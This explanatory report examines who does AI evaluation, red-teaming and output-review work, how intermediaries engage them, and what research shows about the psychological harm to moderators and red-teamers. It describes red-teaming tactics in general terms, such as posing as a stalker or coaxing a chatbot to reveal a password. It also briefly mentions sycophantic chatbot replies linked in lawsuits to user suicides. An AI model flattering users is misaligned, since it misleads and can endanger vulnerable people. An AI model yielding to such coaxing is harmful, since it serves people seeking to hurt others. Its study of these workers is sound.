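# Who should be allowed to do AI evaluation and oversight work, and with what protections

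## What is AI evaluation and oversight work, and who does it?

AI evaluation and oversight work is human work, paid or voluntary, that tests, rates or reviews what an AI system produces. Companies that build chatbots and image generators rely on it before and after release. People try to make a model misbehave, compare its answers to decide which are better, read its conversations with the public, and sort examples of harmful text to train a filter to block similar text. Many of them contract with an intermediary or pick up tasks one at a time through a website, rather than working for the company whose model they check.

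Some of the work is dull and harmless. Some of it exposes workers to violent, sexual or otherwise distressing material day after day, and some of the people who have done it were under 18. This raises the questions of who may do this work, who should do it, and what the companies that depend on it owe the workers.

The debate often includes two related occupations, content moderators and data workers. Content moderators decide whether what users post breaks a platform's rules or the law. "Data worker" is a broader term for anyone who produces, labels or checks data for AI systems, including most of the people described here.

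### Four tasks

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system produce harmful or forbidden output, in order to find its weaknesses. According to *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, a research workshop proposal by Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), the term comes from military scenario testing, which the US government formally established during the Cold War, and computer security specialists later borrowed it. The organisers planned a warm-up exercise on Gandalf, an online platform where players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a secret password. The password is harmless, but the same methods can get a chatbot to write racist abuse, which the tester then has to read. The proposal distinguishes red-teamers who look for bugs and security holes from those who provoke prejudiced or hateful content and so expose themselves to material they helped to create. Testers encounter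 distressing material routinely when red-teaming for harmful content, but seldom when looking for security flaws.

People most often picture the job as rating answers. The worker reads a question and one or more replies from the model, then scores the replies. A rater with medical training might compare two replies about mixing painkillers and mark down the one that leaves out a dangerous interaction. The developer then trains the model to give the kind of reply that raters preferred. In casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, a researcher quotes at length from a Guardian report on Google's raters. The report described thousands of people correcting chatbots in fields as varied as medicine, architecture and astrophysics, and checking whether the replies were safe for the user. Most questions in such fields are ordinary, so this work rarely upsets anyone,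 although a batch of safety questions may be much more upsetting.

Reviewing real conversations differs from rating in that a member of the public wrote the prompt, usually without expecting a stranger to read it. Meta hires outside contractors to read exchanges between users and its chatbot. Some of them told reporters that they repeatedly saw personal data, including phone numbers and email addresses, and two said they had seen selfies (Shibu, 2025, *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*). A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company intentionally limits what personal information contractors see, but allows them access to some of it on projects about personalising the AI. How distressing this work is depends on what users confide. In this report, "output review" means reading, rating or labelling an AI system's responses or its conversations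 with users.

Labelling harmful material serves a different purpose, which is to train safety filters. A safety filter is typically a separate model that reads a prompt or a reply and estimates whether it falls into a forbidden category. It learns the categories from examples that people have already sorted. A labeller might read a short passage, decide whether it depicts sexual violence and grade its severity. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed the best-known case, in which OpenAI relied on outsourced workers in Kenya, paid under $2 an hour, to make ChatGPT less toxic during its development. Labellers cannot avoid distressing material, because a filter needs examples of torture descriptions to recognise them, and somebody has to read those examples first.

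### Project Lily

The clearest recent inside account of output review is *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September. It reports that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations under that codename. Cox had seen instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and a number of real prompts, and had spoken to a person who works with them. Other outlets mostly retold the story, so their coverage adds little evidence. OpenAI's response is stronger evidence, because the company explained to Cox how it filters conversations before contractors receive them, which concedes the central fact.

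A reviewer on OpenAI's Project Lily opens a dashboard and selects a task. The reviewer reads what the user wrote, which may be a whole conversation, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT replies. The criteria mostly concern tone and style. Reviewers look for condescension, emojis, stock "AI-speak" and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily), according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but not "as a chef, I like to...", because it is not a chef and has no likes. Reviewers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy.

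OpenAI has people score replies for sycophancy as part of its effort to reduce it. The stakes are high, because several lawsuits allege that an older, more sycophantic ChatGPT model contributed to users' suicides. One reviewer called the work "very rote" and complained that the rules keep changing and often contradict each other, which makes it hard to score replies consistently.

Nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how much distressing material reaches these reviewers, because neither the number of conversations that contractors read nor the way OpenAI selects them is public, as Landymore (2026) noted in *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Workers Reading People's Private Chats*. Landymore also stressed that Project Lily is not a moderation effort, and OpenAI has a separate process for reviewing the chats of users who appear to be planning to hurt others. That should keep much of the worst material away.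 But people use ChatGPT as a therapist and a friend, and reviewers are told to escalate any task "with potential safety concerns", which means that OpenAI expects such tasks to turn up. A reviewer can escalate a conversation only after reading at least part of it.

Most of the public argument has been about the users. Reviewers do not see usernames, but a summary of the user's earlier chats sometimes appears above the prompt and can include where in the world the user may live. OpenAI runs the conversations through a model called Privacy Filter, which it acknowledges can miss things. When Cox asked where OpenAI tells users that humans may read their chats, the company did not answer, and it pointed to a help page only after publication (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). Two users have filed a proposed class action over the practice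 (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, for users who switch the setting on, and Google tells Gemini chatbot users that people review some saved chats.

### Who engages the workers

Developers get this work done in three main ways. The first is to employ people directly, as Microsoft does with its AI red team. An in-house employee has one employer, which sets the task, pays the wage and can dismiss the worker within the limits of employment law.

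Developers can also go through an outsourcing firm, which employs or engages reviewers on their behalf. Google has bought rating services from several such firms, including Accenture and, formerly, Appen. The developer pays the firm, which pays the reviewers, who may never have direct contact with the developer.

They can also use a digital labour platform, a company whose software allocates paid tasks to workers and often decides their access and pay. People who take small tasks through these platforms are often called crowd workers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which had crowd workers try to make its systems generate harmful content. A crowd worker may have no manager, and the work ends if the software stops offering tasks, even if nobody decided to end it. Volunteers and ordinary users also do some red-teaming, outside all three arrangements.

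These categories overlap. The Project Lily reviewer who picks tasks from a dashboard works much like a crowd worker, but may have gone through a recruiter and signed a contract with a firm. Courts and legislators have to decide which of these features matter, and a worker's rights can depend on what they decide.

In a rating task for ChatGPT, OpenAI decides what it wants the chatbot to do better, supplies the prompts and replies, and funds the project. An intermediary firm such as Mercor hires contractors to review ChatGPT-related material, as Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. The workers have their contracts with Mercor and receive their pay through it. The contract forbids them to use a language model for the task, and a Mercor spokesperson told Cox that the firm immediately removes from the project anyone it confirms has done so.

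Some contractors also check the work of other contractors. Their instructions ban AI-detection software as unreliable, so they look instead for repetitive wording, frequent em dashes and suspiciously fast completion. They must not tell a colleague what made them suspicious. A contractor can therefore start another contractor's removal, which Mercor carries out, and OpenAI, as the client, can end everyone's work at once by closing the project.

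This is the chain for ChatGPT review in general, and Cox does not connect Mercor with Project Lily by name. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) names a recruiter called Crossing Hurdles, the only intermediary that press reports connect with the project, and cites reported pay above $50 an hour on some assignments. A recruiter may add one more company between the developer and the reviewer. The company that chose the material is not the company that signed the contract, so when a worker comes across something disturbing, each can say the other is responsible.

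Long chains also make the workforce hard to count. Project Lily involves hundreds of people. An internal document that Cox obtained mentions more than ten thousand contractors on OpenAI projects, and the Guardian wrote of thousands of raters. We can't add these figures to get a total because they cover different companies and kinds of task, and some people appear in more than one. Contractors move between developers, and one whom Cox interviewed had trained models for various AI companies. Non-disclosure agreements hide much of the rest of the workforce, at least in red-teaming.

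### Permission, competence and fairness

Arguments about this workforce tend to conflate permission, competence and fairness. Permission concerns who the law allows to do the work. Competence concerns whose judgements are good enough to rely on. Fairness concerns whom it is wrong to ask, given what the work may do to them and what else they could be doing. A person can meet any one of these standards and still fail another.

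A worker can be legally allowed to rate AI answers and still give useless ratings. The contractors in Cox's second article are, as far as anyone has reported, adults working under valid contracts. Yet some of them had a chatbot write the human judgements that OpenAI was paying for. Another admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one to sabotage the training.

A researcher can have the skill to run a test without being legally allowed to run it. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), for example, is illegal to make or possess in most countries, with narrow exceptions. An experienced safety researcher may know exactly how to find out whether an image generator will produce it. But if the generator does, the researcher has made CSAM and, outside those exceptions, has committed a crime, however competent they are.

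Work can be permitted and useful but still unfair. The Kenyan labellers were doing lawful work, and ChatGPT's developer found their labels useful. Whether anyone should have offered them that work at that wage depends on evidence about psychological harm and on how much a worker's consent counts when other jobs are scarce. Developers sometimes reply that their reviewers are adults who agreed to the terms, which is a good reason to permit the work but at best a partial reason to consider it fair.

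Choosing the people best suited to this work can also conflict with protecting them. People who have been targets of a particular kind of abuse are often quick to recognise it in a chatbot's reply, including coded forms that others miss, but reading it may also hurt them most. A developer that excludes them for their protection loses some of its best testers, but recruiting them places a greater burden on the people most at risk. The conflict is greater for teenagers, who know better than adults how teenagers talk to chatbots, but whom the law protects from work likely to harm them.

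## What does reviewing harmful material do to content moderators?

Most research on the psychological harm of reviewing disturbing material concerns content moderators, whom social media companies hired in large numbers before AI companies began paying people to red-team chatbots. Between a quarter and just over half of the moderators in these studies report serious distress, depending on the sample and the cut-off. Almost no one has measured moderators' mental health before they started the job, so it is much harder to tell how much of that distress the work causes.

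### Two surveys with one questionnaire

Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, ran one of the first large surveys of moderators. They recruited through professional networks and social media posts, and encouraged respondents to pass the survey on to colleagues. To keep the survey anonymous, they did not ask about employers. Of the 213 people who started, 188 completed the CORE-10, a ten-item questionnaire about the past week that covers anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, everyday functioning and risk to oneself. Each item is scored from 0 to 4, and a total above 10 is in the clinical range, with 25 or above considered severe. In this sample, 53.0% scored in the clinical range, and 47.6% scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression.

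Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, repeated the survey at an international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. Company staff sent the link to about 200 moderators, and 160 took part. The detailed results show moderate to severe distress in 24.4% of participants, slightly less than the "over a quarter" reported in the abstract and the "just over a quarter" in Middlesex University's *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content* (2025).

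The 53.0% and 24.4% figures use different cut-offs, so they do not contradict each other. The first counts everyone in the clinical range, including mild cases, and the second leaves out the mild cases. Spence and DeMarco do not report the share of the company's moderators in the clinical range, but they do report that 56.9% scored healthy or low, which leaves 43.1% in that range.

| | Spence and colleagues, anonymous survey | Spence and DeMarco, one company |
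|---|---|---|
| Clinical range (11 or more) | 53.0% | 43.1% |
| 13 or more | 47.6% | 33.75% |
| Moderate to severe | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Healthy range | 6.9% | 24.4% |
| Low wellbeing (separate scale) | 27.4% | 28.8% |

With the same cut-off, the gap shrinks from almost 29 percentage points to between 10 and 14.

The known differences between the two groups explain little of the remaining gap in CORE-10 scores. Only 28.7% of the company's moderators saw distressing content daily, against 40.8% in the anonymous survey. At the company, daily exposure was associated with scores about four and a half points higher, so this difference in exposure would account for only about half a point. The company also had more men, and women scored about two points higher than men in the anonymous survey, which accounts for less than half a point more. Location should have raised the company's scores, because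 nearly all its moderators worked in Asia or North America, where moderators in the anonymous survey scored higher than those in continental Europe.

The remaining differences between the surveys are how moderators were recruited and where they worked. People hurt by the job have more reason to answer a survey about it, as Spence and DeMarco acknowledge of the earlier work. Their own 80% response rate largely removes that problem, but the moderators received the survey link from their employer. A peer reviewer of their paper, based in Asia, warned that staff in very hierarchical companies tend to rate their employer's services favourably even in anonymous surveys. The company also runs a wellbeing service tailored to moderators, and a firm that lets researchers survey its staff is unlikely to be among the worst employers. Because the two surveys differ in all these respects, comparing them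 can't show which matters most. The company figures are probably a fair estimate for a firm that takes some care of its moderators, but neither survey provides an estimate for the industry.

Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) found much higher CORE-10 scores in *Beyond Content Exposure*, a study of 134 current and former moderators in Africa, most of whom had worked on Meta's platforms or TikTok. The African moderators averaged 21.9, compared with 10.69 for the entertainment company's moderators, and 55% of them scored in the moderate-to-severe or severe range, which starts at 20. The Spence surveys' percentages include everyone above mild, so comparing the percentages understates the difference.

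Abdelkadir and colleagues conclude that African moderators are worse off than moderators elsewhere, and their 15 interviews make that plausible. Interviewees described job adverts for "customer service" or "translation" that hid what the work was, work permits that expired while the employer delayed renewal, and pay too low to cover an outside therapist. But the comparison group came from a single company. The researchers also recruited through online groups of moderators, and 62% of those who replied had already left the job. The eleven-point gap is too large to dismiss, although some of it is probably due to who responded.

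Researchers also disagree about what an ordinary score is. Spence and DeMarco cite a general-population average of 4.7, while Abdelkadir and colleagues cite 9.9. The distress score of the company's moderators was more than double the first figure but only slightly above the second.

### Does more exposure mean more distress?

In both Spence surveys, moderators with more exposure had more symptoms, a pattern researchers call a dose–response effect. In the anonymous survey, moderators who saw something distressing every day scored 3.35 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it less than monthly, after adjusting for age, sex, location and time in the job. They also scored higher for secondary trauma (trauma symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering). General wellbeing did not vary with exposure.

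Spence and DeMarco found the same pattern at the company. Scores differed by 4.68 points between moderators who saw distressing material daily and those who saw it less than monthly, but by only about 0.2 points between those who saw it weekly or monthly and those who saw it less often. This is evidence that daily exposure is associated with harm, but it gives little support to the idea that distress rises steadily with each extra encounter.

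Both surveys relied only on moderators' own reports of how often they saw distressing material. Someone who is already anxious or depressed may find more of the material distressing, so some of the correlation could exist because distress increases reported exposure.

Spence and colleagues then added three features of the workplace to their analysis: whether moderators talked to colleagues about difficult material, whether they got feedback on how their work helped users, and whether they felt bad about taking breaks. The gap for daily exposure fell from 3.35 points to 1.07, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance. The share of variation in distress explained by the analysis rose from about 9% to 31%. They concluded that good colleagues and feedback protect moderators from the effects of the content, but their analysis does not establish this because they did not test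 whether exposure mattered less for people with good support. A moderator who is becoming depressed may also withdraw from colleagues. Similarly, the researchers note that trouble disengaging from the work to take breaks could be a symptom of distress.

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found that the hours per day moderators spent on distressing material did not predict the severity of their depression or PTSD (post-traumatic stress disorder, whose symptoms include intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders and constant alertness). The researchers surveyed 166 moderators who worked for contractors, targeting workers in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Most of them spent about four hours a day or less on such material, perhaps because their employers cap it, so there was little variation in hours to analyze. The result is compatible with the Spence surveys,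 because a moderator who does four hours a day may be no worse off than one who does two, while both are worse off than someone who rarely sees anything disturbing.

### Coping and wellbeing services

Most moderators in the anonymous survey coped by turning to colleagues, and those who did reported less distress and secondary trauma, according to a companion paper, *Content moderator coping strategies*. Those who smoked and drank more reported more symptoms. People who used their employer's wellbeing services were no less distressed than those who didn't.

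Spence and DeMarco used a standard measure of coping styles at the entertainment company. Moderators who tackled problems directly, for instance by planning what to do next, had less distress and secondary trauma and better wellbeing. Those who relied on denial, substance use or other forms of avoidance did worse on all three. The study doesn't support a conclusion about emotion-focused coping, such as seeking comfort from others, because the results section links it to lower distress in one sentence and higher distress in the next.

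About two-thirds of the company's moderators used its wellbeing service at least occasionally. Users had somewhat fewer symptoms of secondary trauma than non-users but did not differ significantly in general distress or wellbeing. The service may still have helped them, since people often seek help because they feel bad. If users started out worse than non-users, a survey taken at one time could miss their improvement. Moderators viewed the service more favorably than the symptom scores would suggest, with 60.6% saying it made them feel heard or valued and 40.0% saying they thought it improved their mental health.

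The 31% who worried at least somewhat about confidentiality had clearly worse distress, secondary trauma and wellbeing. In the African interviews, moderators told Abdelkadir and colleagues that what they said to company counsellors reached managers and coworkers. One also calculated that two therapists could see about a fifth of the 200 people on a shift. According to *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a paper about protecting the mental health of people who test AI systems, some moderators avoid counselling because they are afraid of traumatising the counsellor with what they have seen, and others because they prefer to leave work at work. Trials of protective measures can measure benefit better than these surveys.

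### What clinicians found

Questionnaires of this kind are screening tools, so a high score is not a diagnosis. Besides their international survey, Gauthier and colleagues recruited 19 moderators in the Seattle area and a comparison group of 26 data labellers and technical support workers who did not expect to see distressing content. The groups were similar in age, income and education. Everyone completed questionnaires and a structured diagnostic interview with a trained clinical interviewer.

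Five of the 19 moderators (26.3%) probably had PTSD according to the questionnaire, almost the same share as in the international sample (25.9%), but only one (5.3%) did according to the interviews. The moderators also passed the questionnaire cut-off for depression more often (42.1%) than the comparison group of labellers and support workers (30.8%), but the groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance. Exposure to the content may therefore not explain all of the moderators' high depression scores.

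Interviewers did rate the moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe than the comparison group's, but the scoring procedure weakens this evidence. Interviewers scored symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators qualified but only one person in the comparison group did, so the other 25 scored zero by default. The findings on depression are more informative. Three moderators and nobody in the comparison group had a current mood disorder, and 57.9% of the moderators had a history of major depression, against 26.9% of the comparison group, though some of those episodes may have come before the job. Three months later, the groups no longer differed on depression.

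*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, a case report from a Barcelona hospital (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024), describes a 35-year-old woman with no psychiatric history who had moderated content for five years, including images of sexual assault and paedophilia. For a year she had suffered daily panic attacks, intrusive images, insomnia and vivid nightmares. She was intensely afraid for her son's safety but avoided being near him. Therapy and the antidepressant sertraline helped only partly, and most symptoms persisted. Her fears matched what she had watched, which makes the work a likely cause, although a single case cannot show how often moderators suffer such serious harm.

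The largest set of diagnoses comes from Kenya, where former Facebook moderators are suing Meta and its outsourcing contractor, Samasource Kenya. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, CNN, 2024) reports that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 of the 185 claimants and classed 81% of them, about 117 people, as having severe PTSD. News reports often say that more than 140 had severe PTSD, but that number is closer to the total with any diagnosis. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* lists generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder among the conditions. In an affidavit that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes, Kanyanya wrote that many were "still in a precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped moderating.

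We can't tell from these diagnoses how common PTSD is among moderators. People sue over an injury because they believe they have one, and these claimants then volunteered for an examination whose results would support their case. Foxglove, a UK non-profit that backs the lawsuit, said that moderation had traumatised "100 percent" of the former moderators tested, but this describes only those who came forward. Even if the 41 claimants whom Kanyanya did not assess were all healthy, 63% of the claimants would have severe PTSD. The reports do not give the number of people who moderated for Samasource between 2019 and 2023, when the claimants worked there, so we can't calculate a similar minimum for the whole workforce. The claimants had also lost their jobs, which can damage mental health.

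Still, a senior psychiatrist made these diagnoses after assessing each person, which makes them stronger evidence than most of the surveys. If he is right, more than a hundred people from one firm became severely ill, and many stayed ill long after the exposure ended. That would be hard to explain by a few unusually vulnerable recruits.

### How watching can cause trauma

Psychologists recognised long before social media that people can develop trauma symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering. They have studied social workers, police officers and lawyers who deal with victims, among others. The symptoms of secondary trauma resemble those of PTSD. Vicarious trauma, a related idea, adds a lasting change in how people see themselves and the world. For instance, a moderator who has removed many videos of rape may come to see every stranger as a possible attacker. One South African moderator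 whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed had stopped taking evening walks and using Uber for this reason.

Content moderators can be diagnosed with PTSD from the material they review, under the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5. Repeated or extreme exposure to the details of traumatic events can count as a trauma, but exposure through screens counts only if it is part of someone's work. A person who happens on a beheading video at home does not qualify under this rule.

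Gauthier and colleagues explain the process through social fear learning. In ordinary fear learning, something terrible happens to a person, and sights or sounds from that moment later trigger fear on their own. In social fear learning, a person forms the same kind of association by watching something terrible happen to someone else. This is usually useful, since anyone who has seen a car crash at a badly designed junction will be careful there. Social fear learning draws on the amygdala, a part of the brain also involved in learning fear directly. One of the Kenyan claimants developed a fear of dotted patterns after seeing an image of maggots crawling out of a decomposing hand.

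Learned fear alone would not predict very high rates of illness. Only about 4% of people who experience a potentially traumatic event develop PTSD, and watching such an event is generally less likely to cause lasting illness than being in direct danger. Gauthier and colleagues therefore argue that volume sets moderation apart. A paramedic may attend a few terrible scenes in a week. A moderator can judge hundreds or thousands of items in a day, often with 10 to 30 seconds for each, so even a small risk per item could add up.

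The volume explanation is plausible but poorly tested. Spence and colleagues found no link between time in the job and distress, although people who had moderated for longer should be worse off if risk simply accumulated. This may be because the most affected people had left before the survey, or because those who stay become desensitised. Negative thoughts about oneself and the future were the strongest and most consistent predictor of symptoms in both of Gauthier's samples. These thoughts are also common in depression, so they may be part of the illness rather than its cause.

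### Who is missing from the studies

None of these researchers assessed moderators before they took the job. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing firm TaskUs, where its researchers work, starting in the moderators' first three months. The firm offered the moderators a resilience programme during the study, and their average secondary traumatic stress stayed at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50. This is somewhat reassuring, but TaskUs tries to screen out high-risk applicants, and the study had no control group.

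Only 131 of the 311 had a third measurement, taken at 11 to 16 months. Some of the others had started too late to have one, and the researchers could not tell how many had quit or simply not replied. The 180 without a third measurement had begun with higher average stress, at 21.8 against 20.2 (calculated from the published averages). The difference is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if people who struggled were more likely to leave.

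Studies of current staff only will miss anyone who quit because of the work. Among TikTok moderators in Africa, Abdelkadir and colleagues found an average CORE-10 score of 21.1 for those who had left and 17.2 for those still in the job. They interpret the difference as lasting damage. It could also mean that the most distressed people leave first, or that unemployment adds to distress, since former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who had not.

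Non-disclosure agreements keep other moderators out of the research. African moderators said that theirs forbade them to reveal which platform they worked for, where the office was or what they saw. The researchers did not try to recruit current Meta moderators, fearing that the company would be watching them closely. Secrecy may also harm moderators. In Gauthier's international sample, moderators who had told fewer people about their work had worse PTSD and depression, although people who feel worse may also talk less. The firm in Spence and DeMarco's study does not want its dataset shared, so outside researchers cannot easily check the results.

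No study here reports including anyone under 18, and nobody has measured how this work affects 16-year-olds. The youngest age band in the anonymous survey and at TaskUs began at 18, and the youngest person at the entertainment company was 19. Gauthier and colleagues required participants to be at least 18, and Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited only adults. Press accounts of the Kenyan case do not give the claimants' ages, though Foxglove described them as usually young people who had just finished their education.

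## Does red-teaming an AI system cause the same harm?

Red-teamers can read the same kinds of material as content moderators, but they have to get an AI system to produce it first, which could make the work more harmful in some ways and less harmful in others. Only a few small studies have measured how red-teaming affects people, and none included a follow-up months later, so much of the argument relies on comparisons with other jobs.

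### How the two jobs differ

A moderator judges what a stranger has already posted. If the post is a death threat, the moderator had no part in writing it.

To test whether a chatbot will help a stalker, a red-teamer first has to imagine what a stalker would want, such as a way to find out where an ex-girlfriend now lives. The red-teamer then writes as the stalker and, if the chatbot refuses, tries a more convincing story. When the chatbot complies, the red-teamer reads the answer, rates how harmful it is, records how the attack worked and starts again.

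Sometimes the tester plays the potential victim, as when an adult poses as a teenager. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice.

A day without terrible material is a good one for a moderator, but it leaves a red-teamer with little to show, because the red-teamer's job is to get the system to produce such material. Gillespie and colleagues quote one red-teamer who proposed "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work" as a motto for the job.

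### Harms that red-teaming could add or reduce

The most obvious harm that red-teaming adds is guilt. Psychologists use the term moral injury for the guilt or shame that can follow when people do, fail to prevent or witness something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Moderators can suffer it from witnessing what strangers post, but a red-teamer who has spent an hour coaxing a chatbot into describing a rape is partly responsible for the description.

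Red-teamers might also start to identify with the people they play. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a study of moderators, data labellers and red-teamers, describes a tester who read white supremacist blogs to learn the language used there and then shared it with the team. Someone who practises a racist's arguments for weeks may begin to find them natural, or worry about being so good at them. Gillespie and colleagues compare this to the "loss of self" sometimes seen in undercover police officers.

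Desensitisation affects both jobs. One worker in the *AURA* interviews said becoming hardened to harmful content can cloud your judgement. This matters for safety as well as for the worker, because a tester who no longer notices ordinary racial insults won't report a chatbot for producing them.

On the other hand, red-teamers usually know roughly what is coming, because they prompted the model for it. They may also be able to choose their topics and stop when they want. The nine red-teamers in the *AURA* survey spent a median of 15 hours a week on such content, and 1.5 hours at a stretch. Most of the 67 people surveyed spent 30 to 40 hours a week on it. One occasional red-teamer found a walk or a game of Tetris enough after a disturbing image, but thought that anyone doing the work for six and a half hours a day should be forced to play it.

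This control depends on who runs the project. In *Going PLACES* (2026), students tested image generators, and researchers discouraged repetitive prompts and well-known harms and asked for new ones specific to the region. That makes sense for finding flaws, but it also pushes testers away from the topics they are used to. Another red-teamer in the *AURA* interviews said the team's schedule was always overbooked.

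Red-teamers also know that the output is synthetic. Getting a chatbot to describe a child being beaten should therefore cause less grief and helplessness than a moderator feels when watching a video of a real beating, knowing it is too late to help. Knowing that no child was hurt may not help with guilt, though.

### The comparison with other professions

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teaming carries mental health risks of its own. They call the work "interactional labor" because the tester creates the distressing material together with the model. Their central claim is that taking part in something distressing can harm people in ways that watching it does not. They cite research showing that US veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than those who had not, even after researchers adjusted for exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse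 workers also have raised rates of depression and anxiety.

Unlike soldiers and slaughterhouse workers, who kill, red-teamers harm nobody. In response to this objection, Pendse and colleagues point to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory task. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker, but still measurable, when they communicated with her only by text. So people can find it stressful to inflict harm that they know is simulated. But stress during one session doesn't show that red-teaming causes lasting illness, and the weaker response to text suggests that testing a chatbot is less risky than testing a lifelike video generator.

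Pendse and colleagues then look for protective practices in four professions that share parts of the job. Actors' work is the most similar, because they also speak as people they would hate to be. Some actors who played depressed or dying patients for medical students developed similar symptoms. Theatre teachers therefore recommend "de-roling", a routine for leaving the character behind, and debriefing, in which actors discuss how the part made them feel. A red-teamer could think of the malicious user as a separate person and use a separate computer profile for attacks. Pendse and colleagues also propose an organisation, modelled on actors' unions, that could bargain for paid debriefing time.

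Red-teamers and therapists both feel that their work never ends, since there is always another way to abuse a model or another patient to treat. This can lead to compassion fatigue, a gradual loss of compassion caused by the job. Researchers advise clinics to vary each social worker's cases. Pendse and colleagues likewise suggest that managers vary red-teamers' projects, and they encourage red-teamers to see their work as part of a wider effort to keep people safe.

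Conflict photographers have to look closely at suffering to document it. Some treat disturbing images as something whose dose matters, like radiation, and write down their own warning signs, such as drinking more or doubting the point of the job. Before a viewing session, they may imagine putting on a protective raincoat. Some newsrooms also have staff who look out for distressed coworkers. Pendse and colleagues think current or former red-teamers could do the same in AI companies.

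Pendse and colleagues draw on moderators' ways of coping with repetition. Moderators shrink images, turn off the sound and talk to colleagues, and they are more motivated when they hear that their work helped someone. AI companies could pay former moderators to support red-teamers, keep counsellors independent of management and tell red-teamers which safety features resulted from their attacks.

This is largely an argument from analogy. Pendse and colleagues did not interview red-teamers or test any of these practices on them. They also overstate one of their main comparisons, writing that 93.1% of the moderators in Spence and colleagues' survey had moderate to severe distress. The correct figure is 34.6%, and 93.1% is the share who fell anywhere outside the healthy range. The analogies are a good source of ideas, and a routine like de-roling requires so little that a company could try it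 without waiting for proof. But comparisons with actors and photographers don't show how many red-teamers become ill.

### What red-teamers report

Much of the direct evidence that red-teamers suffer moral injury comes from *AURA*, which reports that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves. This finding is based on interviews and written answers, not a measured correlation. Only nine of the 67 people surveyed and seven of the 22 interviewed did any red-teaming, and most of those also moderated or labelled content. Zhang and colleagues later showed their list of eleven challenges to 14 content workers, and moral injury was among the three the workers agreed with least. Only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, so this is weak evidence against moral injury among red-teamers.

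One red-teamer who worked from a prepared list found it reassuring to think, "I didn't come up with this," which supports the idea that writing the prompts adds to the burden.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), a paper on DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, offers a rare comparison of attacking with reading. Some paid participants tried to make Sparrow break rules, such as the one against threats, and others read conversations and judged whether it had broken them. Afterwards, participants were asked how the task had affected their wellbeing compared with similar tasks without harmful language. They reported a worse effect in 12 of 533 surveys (2.3%) after attacking and in 13 of 209 (6.2%) after judging conversations.

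This is the opposite of what one would expect from Pendse and colleagues' argument, but there are other explanations. Most attacks failed, and in the pilots 106 of 120 attackers said they had seen no harmful language. Attackers could also skip an unpleasant topic before starting, while raters had to read a conversation before deciding whether to skip it. Some attackers did feel guilty. "I do feel bad for some of the negative things I said," one wrote, and the researchers changed the instructions to make clear that they did not take what participants said in their attacks as their own beliefs.

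*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people who reviewed attacks by Anthropic's red-teamers. The 15 reviewers gave 49 responses and on average felt barely upset (0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4) or ashamed (0.24). Anthropic had thought reviewing might be riskier than attacking, so it kept the task for a small group in close contact with the researchers. The results are encouraging about reviewing under good conditions, but they don't measure how the attackers felt, so they don't support Pendse and colleagues' further claim that Anthropic's red-teamers felt positively about their task.

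### Values, labour and harm

Gillespie and colleagues connect the harm to the earlier question of who decides what counts as harmful output. Social media companies first left these decisions to their own engineers, who often underestimated the abuse of women and minorities. AI companies could repeat the mistake if they staff their red teams with similar people.

The natural remedy is to recruit more varied testers, but this raises labour problems. Employees have secure jobs but may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request, and companies may rely too heavily on their few minority employees. Outsourced workers have fewer protections. Volunteers bring a wider range of experience but depend on whatever support the organisers choose to provide. At a large public red-teaming event in 2023, nobody used the on-call therapists, and the organisers took this as a sign that the event was safe. Gillespie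 and colleagues object that people may need help without asking for it.

A more varied team also means more testers will read attacks on people like themselves. One red-teamer in the *AURA* interviews did not want "a team full of white guys" testing a feature, but worried about the long-term effect of repeatedly seeing offensive claims about oneself. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to describe their own marginalisation can become exploitative.

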